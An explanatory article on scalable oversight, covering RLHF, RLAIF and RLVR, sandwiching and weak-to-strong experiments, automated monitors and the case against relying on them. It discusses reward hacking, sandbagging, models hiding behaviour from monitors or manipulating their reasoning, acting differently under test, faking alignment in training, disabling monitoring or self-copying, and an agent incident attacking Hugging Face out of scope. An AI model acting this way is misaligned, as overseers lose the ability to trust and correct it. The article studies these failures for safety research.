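# Scalable oversight: can automated methods replace or supplement weak human supervision?

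## What scalable oversight is and how supervision trains a model

Scalable oversight is the problem of supervising AI systems reliably on tasks where they may outperform their supervisors. Developers train language models partly on human judgments. People mark which of a model's outputs they think are better, and training makes similar outputs more likely. This works as long as people can tell good outputs from bad ones. When the outputs are too long, too technical or too numerous for them to check, training also reinforces their mistakes. Researchers have therefore proposed automated methods to take over part of the supervision or make the human part more reliable.

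The term goes back to *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), which describes a designer who can find out whether a system did well, but doesn't have the time or money to do so often. Its example is an office-cleaning robot whose real objective is how happy the user would be after spending a few hours inspecting the result. Nobody will spend those hours on every training example, so the designer relies on quicker signals, such as whether any dirt is visible on the floor. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) focuses instead on systems that may be better than people at most of the skills a task requires. More time and money would allow more frequent evaluation, but they would do little to help a reviewer who lacks the knowledge to judge the work.

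Many practical cases involve both. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Burns, Izmailov et al., 2023) gives the example of a model that writes a million lines of extremely complicated code. At one line a second, a reviewer would need about 278 hours, or seven working weeks, to read it once. The reviewer might still not know whether the code does what the user wanted or is safe to run.

*Safetywashing* (2024), a paper on whether AI safety benchmarks measure safety, records the objection that the term "scalable oversight" is "overly broad" and covers any late-stage work on making AI more capable. It lists this objection, alongside arguments in favour of the field, as a dubious intuitive argument. The objection still has some merit, because a method that simply makes models more accurate also makes them easier to supervise. The narrower question is whether a training signal can be right when the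 unaided supervisor would be wrong.

### Reinforcement learning from human feedback

The standard way to train a model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains the model to produce outputs that people are predicted to prefer. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes the version that OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI started with GPT-3, which could only continue text, and trained it on example answers that contractors wrote until it followed instructions.

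Next, the model writes several answers to the same prompt, and a labeller ranks them. InstructGPT's labellers, a team of about 40 contractors, ranked between four and nine answers at a time. A ranking of nine answers yields 36 pairs, each with a preferred and a rejected answer. The full comparison dataset covered 33,000 prompts.

These pairs serve to fit a reward model, a second network that reads a prompt and an answer and returns a single number, the score r. The fit relies on the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that turns a difference in scores into a probability:

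P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r_A − r_B), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a lead of one point gives 0.73 and a lead of two points gives 0.88. The probability depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding the same constant to every score doesn't change it. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), which applied the idea to short clips of an agent's behaviour, compares it to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings estimates the chance that one beats the other.

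Fitting adjusts the reward model to make the labellers' actual choices as probable as possible. For each pair of answers, it reduces the loss −log sigmoid(r_preferred − r_rejected). If the reward model already scores the preferred answer two points higher, the loss is about 0.13 and the scores change little. If it scores that answer two points lower, the loss is about 2.13 and the scores change much more.

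In the last step the language model answers a fresh set of prompts (31,000 for InstructGPT), with no human labels at all. The reward model scores each answer, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to raise the score. Ouyang and colleagues subtract a penalty as they go, so that the quantity the algorithm maximises is

r(x, y) − β log( π(y | x) / π₀(y | x) )

Here x is the prompt, y the answer, π the probability the model in training gives to y, π₀ the probability the starting model gave to y, and β the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the model near its starting point, because a model that optimises too hard against an imperfect reward model exploits the imperfections. Developers can then collect new comparisons on the improved model's answers and repeat the cycle.

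If a labeller makes a mistake in a comparison, later steps can't catch it, because none of them checks the ground truth, meaning the correct answer established independently of the supervisor's opinion. Random mistakes do less harm than systematic ones. Suppose labellers compare a plain, correct answer with a polished one that contains an error. If they occasionally click the wrong button, the fitted gap between the scores shrinks, but with enough labels the correct answer still scores higher. But if the error is hard to spot and 80% of labellers choose the polished answer, the best-fitting scores put the wrong answer ahead by log 4, or about 1.4 points. Ten times as many labels from the same people would only make that estimate more precise, and the optimisation step would then reward polish over correctness wherever the reward model picks up the same features.

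The Bradley-Terry model has no term for this second kind of error. *B-Pref* (2021), a benchmark for learning from preferences, notes that the model assumes a labeller whose choices vary at random, and that ignoring systematic bias can lead to poor inferences about what people want. InstructGPT's labellers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, but agreement doesn't rule out this kind of error, because people who overlook the same mistake also agree.

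### Reward hacking, AI feedback and verifiable rewards

Reward hacking means gaining reward by exploiting errors in how it is assigned instead of doing the task well. Amodei and colleagues give the example of a cleaning robot that might close its eyes if it is rewarded for seeing no mess, or pour bleach down the drain if it is rewarded for the amount of bleach it uses. Reward hacking that exploits the errors of a human or AI judge is called judge hacking, and it produces answers like the polished wrong one above.

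Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) uses the same procedure as RLHF, but a model supplies the judgments instead of people. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) traces the name to Constitutional AI, a method from the AI company Anthropic in which a model compares answers against written principles.

Reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards (RLVR) takes the reward from an automatic check against ground truth, such as an answer key for mathematics or a test suite for code. Lambert and his collaborators coined the name in late 2024, and DeepSeek R1 made the method famous soon afterwards. RLVR removes the need for a judge's opinion where such a check exists, but much of what people ask models to do has no such check. For these prompts, developers have tried rubrics, which are lists of criteria written for each prompt. A judge model applies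 the criteria one by one, which makes the judging more exact but still relies on a model's judgment.

### How to study oversight before it is needed

Scalable oversight is meant for tasks where nobody knows the correct answer, so nobody can tell whether a method worked. Experiments therefore need substitute tasks where the experimenter knows the answer but the supervisor does not.

One such design is sandwiching, which Ajeya Cotra proposed in 2021 and Bowman and colleagues worked out in detail. The experimenter picks a task on which a model is more capable than ordinary people but less capable than experts. Non-experts then try to get reliable performance out of the model without help from the experts or anything the experts have written. The experts grade the result only after the non-experts are satisfied with it. Researchers hope to find techniques that work on the first attempt, because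 a real supervisor of a superhuman system will have no expert to turn to afterwards.

Bowman and colleagues ran a simplified version. An answer key replaced the experts, and participants could only chat with the model, an Anthropic assistant with 52 billion parameters. One task was MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exam questions from school to professional level. The other was QuALITY, a set of questions about stories of some 5,000 words that take 15 to 30 minutes to read. Participants had five minutes, too little to read the whole story, so they had to rely on the assistant. The table gives the share of questions answered correctly under each arrangement.

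| | MMLU | QuALITY, five minutes |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57.2% | 48.6% |
| Model alone, best prompting method | 65.6% | 66.9% |
| People with the model | 75.4% | 76.8% |
| People with the model, votes weighted by confidence | 78.0% | 86.0% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90.0% | 93.5% |

People using the model did much better than either people or the model alone. The experiment was small, with four participants per task and 100 questions in each condition, after the researchers dropped one participant from each group for outperforming the model unaided. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which a real supervisor would not. Overconfidence was a more serious problem. When the combined vote reached the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right only 81% of the time on MMLU and 88% on QuALITY. Some participants accepted false claims from the assistant because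 the claims sounded plausible and they had no good way to check them.

Sandwiching also becomes harder as models improve, because it needs a task on which experts still do better than the model. Burns and colleagues, then at OpenAI, replaced the human with a small model. This small model is a weak supervisor, meaning a person or model less capable at the task than the model being trained or judged. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those imperfect labels. For comparison, they also trained the same large model on correct answers to estimate the best it could do.

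The measure they introduced for such experiments is the performance gap recovered (PGR), the share of the distance between a lower and an upper reference score that a method closes:

PGR = (result − lower reference) / (upper reference − lower reference)

If the supervisor scores 60%, the large model trained on correct answers scores 80%, and the large model trained on the supervisor's labels scores 70%, the PGR is (70 − 60) / (80 − 60) = 0.5. A PGR of 1 means the large model did as well with the supervisor's labels as with correct answers, and 0 means it did no better than its supervisor.

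The value can also fall below zero. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (Lang, Huang and Li, 2026), a supervisor scored 64.9% on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no reading questions, and the upper reference was 89.9%. The large model scored 61.0% when trained with one method from earlier work, a PGR of −0.16. A PGR is also hard to interpret without the three scores used to calculate it, because it depends on the size of the gap. With ordinary training, the large model gained 1.0 point over this supervisor, a PGR of 0.04, and it gained 1.9 points over a better supervisor, a PGR of 0.18. The gain about doubled, but the PGR more than quadrupled because the gap had shrunk from 25 points to 11.

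A small model is also an imperfect stand-in for a person. Burns and colleagues point out that future models will probably represent human behaviour in detail, so they could copy human errors more easily than today's large models copy a small model's errors. They add that the text used to train current models already contains human-level work on the tasks tested, which may make the large model's ability easier to bring out than a superhuman ability that appears in no text. Either difference would make the experimental results look better than the results of people supervising a superhuman model.

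### Replacing human labels, helping people to label, and making a few labels go further

Three proposals go by the name of scalable oversight, and evidence for one of them is not automatically evidence for the others.

Replacing human labels means that no person judges individual outputs. RLAIF and RLVR both work this way, although people still write the principles, the answer keys and the tests. To justify replacement, someone has to show that training on automated labels works at least as well as training on human ones. Lambert reports that human data is still used in training, and offers the rule of thumb that human preference labels are noisy but low in bias, while AI labels are consistent but high in bias. Bias is the worse defect because collecting more data does not average it out. But the rule describes ordinary preference data, and there is little reason to expect human labels to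 stay low in bias on work that the labellers cannot understand.

When a model helps people to label, a person still decides each label but can use the model's critiques, search results or explanations. This method is useful only if the assisted person does better than both the same person unaided and the model alone. Otherwise, either the help or the person is unnecessary. In Bowman and colleagues' experiment, assisted people did better than both. They scored about ten points higher than the model alone, so the result does not support replacing them with it. In debate, two models argue against each other before a weaker judge. Debate helps people to label if the judge is a person and replaces them if the judge is a model.

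The proposal closest to the 2016 definition is to use a few human labels to steer many automated ones. Amodei and colleagues suggest combining occasional use of the true objective with frequent use of an imperfect proxy. Their robot might learn that the answer to "is the room clean?" predicts the result of a detailed inspection, and later that visible dirt predicts the answer. It would also have to learn when these proxies fail, such as when someone has swept the mess under a rug. RLHF works in a similar way. Its reward model extends a limited set of human comparisons to any number of outputs, so most of the "human" feedback the model receives is automated. This approach works only if the human labels are right and the proxy keeps tracking them while the model optimises against it. The labels can be right if careful human checks are merely expensive, but if people get the answer wrong even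 when they take their time, the automated labels will repeat the error at scale.

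## The case for automating oversight

Human judgment is still the last check on most AI systems, even those trained with RLAIF. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) warns that the person making that check is "fast becoming the weak link". Advocates of automation give several largely independent reasons for handing over some of that person's work, and some of these reasons support much more automation than others.

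### There is too much to read

Models produce more code and text than people can read, and their outputs get longer with each generation. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan et al., 2025), which sets out Google DeepMind's strategy, gives the example of a model that writes legal contracts of several thousand pages. Even expert lawyers would need a very long time to check one, and RLHF needs thousands of judgments. Reviewers also make more mistakes under time pressure. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that the company's model Claude was already doing most of his team's transcript reading.

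Most outputs will go unreviewed unless the review is automated, so an automated reviewer can be useful even if it is worse than a careful person. Suppose a developer's models produce a million outputs a day, ten of them are harmful, and staff can read a thousand. If staff read a random sample, they would catch one harmful output about every hundred days. A monitor that flags 80% of the harmful outputs and 0.1% of the harmless ones would give staff about a thousand outputs to read, including eight of the ten harmful ones. Shah and colleagues propose a similar system, in which a cheap monitor screens everything and passes suspicious or unclear cases to a more expensive one.

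This calculation assumes that the monitor doesn't miss exactly the cases that matter most. If the two outputs it misses are the two most dangerous, an 80% catch rate offers little protection. Rewarding a model for passing the monitor makes this worse, because training then favours whatever the monitor overlooks. Shah and colleagues suggest that developers may want to keep the monitor out of training, because the model could learn to hide bad behaviour instead of dropping it. The argument from volume is therefore stronger for monitoring than for training.

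### Labellers can't reward what they don't recognise

Hiring more reviewers would not help with work that no reviewer understands. Shah and colleagues ask readers to imagine a person rating the moves of AlphaGo, DeepMind's program for the board game Go. If that person mistakes a brilliant move for a blunder, RLHF makes AlphaGo less likely to play it. People can recognise many things they can't do themselves, so RLHF can take a model beyond what its labellers could have written, but not reliably beyond what they can recognise.

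*Modeling Human Beliefs About AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) points out that evaluators may also form false beliefs about what an AI did in a complex task, and that their feedback then poorly reflects what they value. It proposes modelling those beliefs and using them to interpret the feedback, which would keep the human labels but change what developers infer from them.

The argument matters in practice only if models reach the point where people can't understand what they produce. Shah and colleagues see no fundamental obstacle to AI surpassing human level, and they plan for more powerful systems as a serious possibility. In January 2026, Leike thought models had not yet reached this point. He described alignment work at the time as "on easy mode" because researchers could still read and understand their models' output.

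Automated labels also have to be better than human ones, and they aren't always. An AI judge trained to predict human preferences can judge little better than the people it imitates. An automatic check against ground truth can reward a correct answer that no labeller would have recognised, but *Future-as-Label* (2026) notes that existing RLVR methods need tasks whose correctness can be settled at training time. It proposes using real-world outcomes as labels too. For example, a forecast about an election gets its label when officials count the votes. These labels arrive late, and many judgments, such as whether an essay is fair to its subject, have no later outcome to check against.

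### Checking can be easier than producing

A supervisor may not need to be as capable as the model, because checking an answer can be easier than producing one. A sudoku can take an hour to solve but only a minute to check. Complexity theory formalizes this distinction. P is the class of yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve quickly, and NP is the class for which it can quickly check a proposed proof that the answer is yes. Most computer scientists believe the classes differ, although nobody has proved it. Shah and colleagues use P and NP as an analogy for RLHF, in which people rate answers instead of writing them.

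They apply the same idea to criticism. In the contract of several thousand pages, a second model could do the hard work of finding a few lines that defeat the contract's purpose and explaining why they do. A person could then quickly judge whether the objection is right.

Checking is clearly easier for formal proofs that a program can verify, and usually for code that comes with good tests. It is plausibly easier wherever one local flaw is decisive, such as a bug, an invented citation or a loophole. That is much less plausible for a research strategy or a plan whose effects take years to appear, because a reviewer can't judge the whole from any short passage.

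It is easier to show that a contract is flawed than that it is sound, because one bad clause is enough to prove a flaw. If the critic reports nothing, the contract may be fine, or the critic may have missed a flaw or withheld it. A weak checker is therefore enough only if a capable critic really searches for flaws and can explain them to someone who would not have found them. Debate is meant to encourage that search by rewarding each model for exposing the other's errors. Shah and colleagues accept that the analogy has limits, because some problems are harder than anything in NP and some outputs may be too difficult for a person to evaluate. They also consider critiques of critiques, because a person may be unable to tell whether a critique is correct.

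### Supervision that improves along with the models

If AI systems do part of the supervising, supervision can improve as AI does. In *Scalable Oversight and Understanding*, Schwettmann (2025) of Transluce, a research organisation that builds tools for examining AI systems, argues that supervision can keep pace if developers train specialised oversight agents on large amounts of safety-relevant data. Specialisation matters because a general-purpose assistant may become better than people at oversight only once general-purpose models are superhuman, and by then people will already need the help.

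In *Foundation Models for Oversight*, Steinhardt (2026) describes Transluce's plan to train a system he calls an oversight assistant. He would like to ask it whether a model has an objective it wouldn't admit to, whether the model is reward hacking on a particular input, or when the model sandbags, meaning that it performs below its ability in developers' tests.

The plan turns each question into a short Python program that runs an experiment on the model under study. To test for sandbagging, the program has another model write 20 tasks of a described kind, such as moderately difficult coding problems. The model under study answers each task twice, once under a heading that announces a safety evaluation and once without it. A judge model rates the skill of every reply from 0 to 10. The program records whether the replies without the heading scored more than 1.5 points higher on average.

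Running this program shows whether one kind of task produces sandbagging. An overseer wants to know which kinds do, and Bayes' rule connects the two questions:

P(description | gap > 1.5) ∝ P(gap > 1.5 | description) × P(description)

The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". The most probable descriptions are those that are common to begin with and often lead to a large gap. To train a language model to make this inference, Steinhardt has the program print the result before the description. A model that learns to predict the next word of such a record has to infer the description from the result.

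Transluce aims to have an AI assistant write about 100,000 programs, based on experiments described in machine learning papers, and to run each on about 10,000 inputs. That would produce a billion records, or around a trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models read), without human labeling. Steinhardt argues that this training data can never be "wrong", because each record contains what the program actually returned. This is true only in the narrow sense that the output is recorded correctly. A record may correctly show that a judge model gave one set of replies lower ratings, but the judge may have rated them badly, or the heading may have made the model cautious without making it hide any skill.

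Some behaviours are so rare that plausible guesses will almost never find them. A second stage of training therefore uses RLVR, and the assistant gets several attempts at each problem. It proposes a distribution q over prompts x and responses y that should show a given behaviour, and training raises the average value of

log P₀(x) + log P_subject(y | x) − log q(x, y) + λ · Judge(x, y)

P₀ is the probability of the prompt under a model of ordinary text, so the term log P₀(x) favours natural prompts. P_subject is the probability that the model under study would give the response. Subtracting log q rewards variety, and λ sets the weight of the judge's verdict. Steinhardt illustrates this with a search for prompts that make a model switch languages spontaneously. Asking it to switch fails because the judge doesn't count compliance as spontaneous. A question about "saudade", a Portuguese word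 for longing, does better because a natural answer may switch to Portuguese.

In the last stage, the assistant learns to answer plain-language questions with a program, an explanation of why the program captures the question, and inputs that should produce the behaviour. The user can then run the code. This stage relies on answers being easier to check than to produce, since finding a situation in which a model sandbags is much harder than rerunning the experiment.

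Steinhardt's central hypothesis is that any well-defined oversight question can take this form. He supports it with worked examples, but someone still has to make each question well defined, for instance by deciding what counts as a hidden objective. The programs also need access to the probabilities and sometimes the internal workings of the model under study, which outsiders rarely have for the leading commercial models. The project planned to start with models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and check specific predictions before each increase in scale. In a talk on 1 September 2026, *Oversight Foundation Models*, Steinhardt reported that it had already trained assistants of up to 1.1 trillion parameters, but their size alone doesn't show that their answers are reliable.

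### Building a researcher to solve the rest

A more ambitious proposal is to automate research on oversight as well. In July 2023, OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment* announced a team led by Ilya Sutskever and Leike. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured so far and gave it four years to solve the core technical problems of aligning AI systems much smarter than people, which means getting them to do what people intend. Sutskever and Leike argued that human supervision would not scale to such systems. They planned to build "a roughly human-level automated alignment researcher" and use vast amounts of computing power to multiply its work.

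To train this researcher, the team would use AI systems to help evaluate other AI systems and study how models generalise from supervised tasks to unsupervised ones. It would automate the search for problematic behaviour and internal workings. It would also deliberately train misaligned models to check that its methods detected them. The team has since collapsed, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* reports, but the idea has persisted.

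One reason to automate oversight is the shortage of safety researchers. According to Transformer, about 100 researchers worked full-time on catastrophic AI risks when GPT-1 appeared, and that number had grown sixfold by 2025. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith worries about a feedback loop in which AI labour rapidly speeds up the development of more capable AI. If safety work still depends on slow and scarce human labour at that point, it will fall behind unless it turns out to need very little of that labour.

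Leike still holds the core of the 2023 view. He writes that aligning superintelligence directly might be extremely difficult, but that people only need to build "a model that's as good as us at alignment research" and that they trust more than themselves to do it well. He expects that people can supervise this model because its work falls within their expertise. And if people can work out how to align superintelligence, an equally capable model should be able to as well.

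Nobody knows whether people could solve the problem even with plenty of time. Supervision also gets harder when thousands of copies of the automated researcher work at once, because people might not have time to read every result, even if they could understand each one. Leike himself warns that faster progress in capabilities might leave little time to finish the work.

Leike also concedes that his team has made little progress on hard "fuzzy" tasks, which have no clear way to score the result, despite focusing its scalable oversight research on them for much of 2025. Automated alignment research is itself a fuzzy task, but he argues that researchers can measure progress in many parts of it, for instance through PGR or through audits in which one model tries to provoke another into misbehaving and a third judges the outcome. Anthropic has since tested AI agents on one measurable part, training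 models to avoid common failures such as deception. Where models lack good research judgment, Leike suggests letting them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication protects against lucky results but not against a measure that rewards the wrong thing. Even if only the engineering were automated, he says, human researchers would still get far more done.

Shah and colleagues also want to automate alignment research where feasible to speed up the work, but automation is not its main aim.

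### How much of the judging to leave to people

These proposals give people different roles. RLVR and RLAIF remove people from individual judgments. Under Leike's plan, people would supervise the automated researcher, which would then work on the problem of superintelligence. Steinhardt's assistant reports to a person who can rerun its experiments.

Google DeepMind's strategy, amplified oversight, uses AI to strengthen human judgment. Shah and colleagues want feedback as good as a person could give if they understood all the reasons behind an output and could reflect on it without limit. They generally keep people involved in training, evaluation and monitoring. Some parts of human judgment could pass to AI as trust in it grows, and they leave open what form the human role should take.

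One reason to keep a person involved in oversight is accuracy. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), also mostly from Google DeepMind, treat amplified oversight in *Human-AI Complementarity* as the challenge of combining people and AI, even once the AI surpasses human experts. Combining them can improve accuracy only if they make different mistakes. Suppose a person and a model each judge 80% of cases correctly. Choosing between their answers gains nothing if they fail on the same 20%, but a perfect rule for choosing would score 100% if they never fail together. Any gain depends on knowing which to believe in a given case. The gain could also shrink as models improve, if there are fewer cases where the person is right and the model is wrong.

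The other reason concerns values. Whether a clause defeats the purpose of a contract depends on what the client wanted, and being better at drafting contracts doesn't give a model the authority to decide that. Shah and colleagues keep people in the loop to uphold human values. But they acknowledge that people may be systematically biased even on fairly simple questions, in which case developers might have to model the bias and correct for it automatically.

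## The case against relying on automated oversight

Critics of automated oversight object to relying on it, above all for systems whose work nobody can check, though they rarely deny that it catches mistakes people would miss. Some think it cannot work for such systems, while others say only that nobody has shown that it does. The second claim is weaker, but it may be reason enough not to build such a system if its failures could not be undone.

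### Who checks the overseer

A developer who uses one model to judge another has to check whether the judge is accurate. People can compare its verdicts with their own, but only on cases they can decide themselves. For other cases, the developer can use another model to check the judge, but that model needs checking too. However many models the developer adds, the last one is either checked by people or not checked at all.

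Suppose an automated judge agrees with experts on 95% of a thousand test cases. The test includes only cases the experts could answer, so it leaves out the ones that made an automated judge necessary. If those cases make up a tenth of the real work and the judge gets half of them right, its overall accuracy is about 90%, not the 95% measured by the test. More than half of its errors would be on cases the experts couldn't check.

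Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment stress-testing at Anthropic, makes the lack of ground truth central to *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025). If a person can read a transcript and see that something went wrong, developers can fix the problem and try again. They lose that ability with a system smarter than they are, because its work may be too complex to follow and its faults too subtle to catch. Hubinger therefore wants oversight that keeps up with stronger models without anyone supplying correct answers. In November 2025, he thought developers hadn't really faced this problem yet, because people could still understand what the models were doing, although some transcripts were so long that a model's help was useful.

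The leading AI companies plan to have models help supervise their successors. Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the alignment research organisation Resolution, said in a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours that a perfect superintelligence could perhaps supervise the training of all its predecessors, but the predecessors come first. Weaker models therefore have to guide stronger ones, and nobody knows whether that works. Small losses could add up over generations if nobody outside the chain can correct them. In an invented example where each generation keeps 99% of what mattered in the previous one's standards, about 60% is left after fifty generations.

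Taken strictly, though, this argument would rule out a lot of ordinary science. People trust thermometers at temperatures they could never check by touch. They do so because they understand how thermometers work, have checked them against familiar events such as boiling water, and have found that thermometers built on different principles agree. People could come to trust an AI judge in the same ways, but it would be harder. Agreement between AI judges is weaker evidence if they share the same errors. An AI judge might also behave differently when it is being tested, which a thermometer does not, and Hubinger sees signs that models are getting better at recognizing tests.

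Understanding how a judge works would help most, because it would provide evidence that doesn't depend on the judge's verdicts. Hubinger sees no fundamental reason why examining a model's internal workings should get harder as the model improves. He argues that a more capable model may be better at behaving well in a test, but isn't clearly better at doing so without thinking about the test.

Experience with models' written reasoning is less encouraging. OpenAI has relied mainly on chain-of-thought monitoring, which means reading the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. The company rewards results and tries not to reward or punish the reasoning, so that training gives the model no direct incentive to hide anything there. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, reports in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company can rely on this method less and less. He gives several causes. The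 reasoning now mixes with messages to people and other AI systems, many of which OpenAI has to supervise. Models have also become better at manipulating their own reasoning and can do more without writing it down. He hopes that monitors with direct access to a network's internals can make up for some of the loss.

A developer could also end the chain with a weaker model that people already trust. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* quotes Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist at the safety research group Redwood Research, who says that basic scalable oversight methods have worked better than he expected, but that he expects much to break down once models are "qualitatively very superhuman". At that point, the trusted model may be too weak to follow the work it oversees.

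### Telling supervisors what they already believe

Oversight would be much easier if a supervisor could ask a model what it knows and get an honest answer. *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021), a report by Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center, explains why ordinary training may not produce honest answers. Latent knowledge is information a model has worked out internally but doesn't express.

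The report's example is a vault that protects a diamond. The vault's machinery is too complicated for people to operate, so an AI runs it. One part of the AI, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show for a planned sequence of actions. The AI then chooses actions whose predicted video looks good to people. This fails if a thief takes the diamond and puts a picture of it in front of the camera, because the video still looks fine. The predictor may well represent the theft, since it has to track what happens in the vault to get the video right.

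The developers therefore train another part, the reporter, to read the predictor's internal state and answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the vault?" People watch the videos and supply the answers used for training. This training could produce a direct translator, which reports what the predictor represents about the diamond, or a human simulator, which predicts what a person would conclude from the video and reports that.

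| What happens | Camera shows | Human answer | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The diamond stays in place | Diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in plain view | Empty stand | No | No | No |
| A thief takes it and puts up a picture | Diamond | Yes | No | Yes |

As long as people see every theft in the training data, both reporters answer every question correctly. Their loss is the same, so training on this data doesn't favor the direct translator, and adding more examples of the same kind wouldn't change that.

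Mistaken labels make matters worse. Suppose people label 10,000 videos and a picture fools them in 20. The human simulator matches all 10,000 labels and the direct translator only 9,980, so training favours the simulator, which repeats the human mistakes. Dropping the videos people are unsure about doesn't help, because people who have been fooled feel sure. Extra cameras or AI assistants would expose more thefts, but a human simulator could then learn to predict what people with this extra help would conclude.

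Christiano, Cotra and Xu look for a method that would work even in the worst case, so they test each proposal by trying to construct a plausible story in which it fails. One proposal is to favour simple or fast reporters, because imitating a person's whole train of thought seems like more work than reading off a fact. But imitation is easy if the predictor already models people in detail. If the predictor also thinks about the world in concepts unlike ours, translating its knowledge into our terms could be more complicated than imitating a person. Such a story shows that the labels don't guarantee an honest reporter, but not that a real network would learn the dishonest one.

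Researchers can test what networks learn by training a model on labels with known mistakes and seeing whether it repeats them, as work on weak-to-strong generalization does. Hubinger points to a different experiment, in which researchers trained a model on documents about an invented model that panders to reward models in several specific ways. They then trained it to show some of those behaviours, and it showed the others too. Developers might similarly describe an honest model, reward honesty where they can check it, and get honesty elsewhere as well. However, the documents in the experiment had described which behaviours belonged together, and the researchers could check all of them. Nobody could check everything a superhuman model did, so nobody could confirm that its honesty extended beyond the cases developers had checked.

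### Questions without a correct answer

The diamond is either in the vault or not, even if nobody can tell, but no comparable fact decides how bluntly a medical assistant should deliver bad news. A model may know more medicine than any doctor, but its answer to that question can only be accurate about what people would think if they considered it carefully. Labels that people give quickly record their first impressions, which may be quite different from their considered views.

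People may also still disagree after careful thought. Suppose 60% prefer the blunt answer and 40% the gentle one. The Bradley-Terry model then puts the blunt answer ahead by log 1.5, or about 0.41 points. This score summarises opinion accurately, but a model that optimises hard for it will be blunt with nearly everyone. The labels don't determine whether the model should follow the majority, adapt to each person or ask first, which is another value question.

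Some advocates of automation accept that people have to supply this part. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Hilton, Buhl and colleagues, 2025), which Irving co-authored, lists "good human input" among the things debate needs to solve the supervision problem. It also lists a guarantee that the models explore enough during training, and a solution to obfuscated arguments, which are false arguments so complicated that neither debater can find the flaw.

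Researchers can still test whether a judge predicts people's considered views by giving a group the relevant facts, the best arguments on each side and plenty of time, then comparing their conclusions with the judge's. Current models may do fairly well on such a test. Adrià Garriga-Alonso, a former Redwood researcher, told Transformer that training on human text gives models a "fairly innate" understanding of human values. But the test only covers questions people can understand once someone explains them. If an AI system does the explaining, it may also shape the views the judge is supposed to predict.

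A model can understand what people value without acting on it. Pachocki distinguishes goal alignment, which is trying to accomplish the goal it was given, from value alignment, which is applying broad principles sensibly when instructions are unclear or the situation is unfamiliar. Developers often train for value alignment with reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), which he considers very effective in the average case but brittle in situations that training did not cover. His example is the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents attacked the AI platform Hugging Face. The agents followed a rule against manipulating people, but took other actions that were out of scope and against the spirit of what they had learned elsewhere.

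### Failing for the first time when it counts

Developers tune their oversight methods on the models they have. If a method works until models become much stronger, its first serious failure may be one that nobody can correct. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls this "oneshotness" in *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. One of his examples is Viking 1, a NASA lander that worked on Mars for six years before its battery began to fail. NASA could repair it only by sending new software. In 1982 an update meant to help the battery overwrote the data that the lander needed to aim its antenna, and NASA never regained contact, so it could not fix the error. Developers would be in a similar position if an AI system disabled their monitoring or copied itself beyond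 their reach.

Hubinger calls the corresponding task "one-shotting alignment". Developers would have to choose a training setup they are confident in, even though they can't always understand what it is doing or tell whether it is succeeding. He worries most about training models on long projects, such as running a business for profit, because these reward gathering resources and influence. A model that acquired its own long-term goals this way might behave well during training to keep them. It would earn the same reward as an aligned model, so training would not correct it. This is the same problem as the vault, with good behaviour in place of correct answers. In early 2024 Hubinger put the chance of a catastrophe by this route at 20–25%. Almost two years later he still found it the most concerning route, but said developers had barely encountered it because they had done little training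 of this kind.

Irving has seen a harmless case of safety training failing to carry over to a new task. He told 80,000 Hours that his team at DeepMind had trained a chatbot called Sparrow to answer factual questions without saying racist things. When they trained it on poetry too, it stayed inoffensive on factual questions but readily wrote racist poems. Developers usually respond to such failures by changing the data or the algorithm, which they can do because they see the failure. Irving expects a much larger shift than the one from factual questions to poetry when models pass human level, and there is no data yet from models above that level.

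Garriga-Alonso thinks alignment is much easier than people expected because developers can fail many times and learn from each failure. Transformer reports that he believes no new model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage, because new models need a lot of capital and improve relatively slowly during training, and because progress so far has been extremely smooth. Jan Leike likewise expects Anthropic to develop its safeguards step by step along with its models. Researchers can also practice on "model organisms", models they deliberately give a known fault, and measure whether a method finds or removes it.

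This is a good answer to the claim that everything must work the first time, as long as developers notice their failures. But capabilities can improve smoothly while people steadily lose the ability to spot what is wrong. The Hugging Face attack supports Garriga-Alonso's argument to the extent that people discovered it and could learn from it. A history of corrected mistakes leaves out the failures nobody discovered, so we can't use it to estimate how common those are. Model organisms help because researchers plant the fault and know about it in advance, but only if it resembles the one that a stronger model would develop by itself.

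### Yudkowsky and Irving

Yudkowsky and Irving debated these questions for 90 minutes in August 2026 at ILIAD III, an alignment conference. *Transcript: Yudkowsky & Irving debate scalable oversight* (gustaf, 2026) opens with a survey of their disagreements, in which each raised or lowered a hand to show how strongly he disagreed. Yudkowsky first proposed that aligning superintelligence is roughly beyond the reach of current human institutions or anything close to them, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

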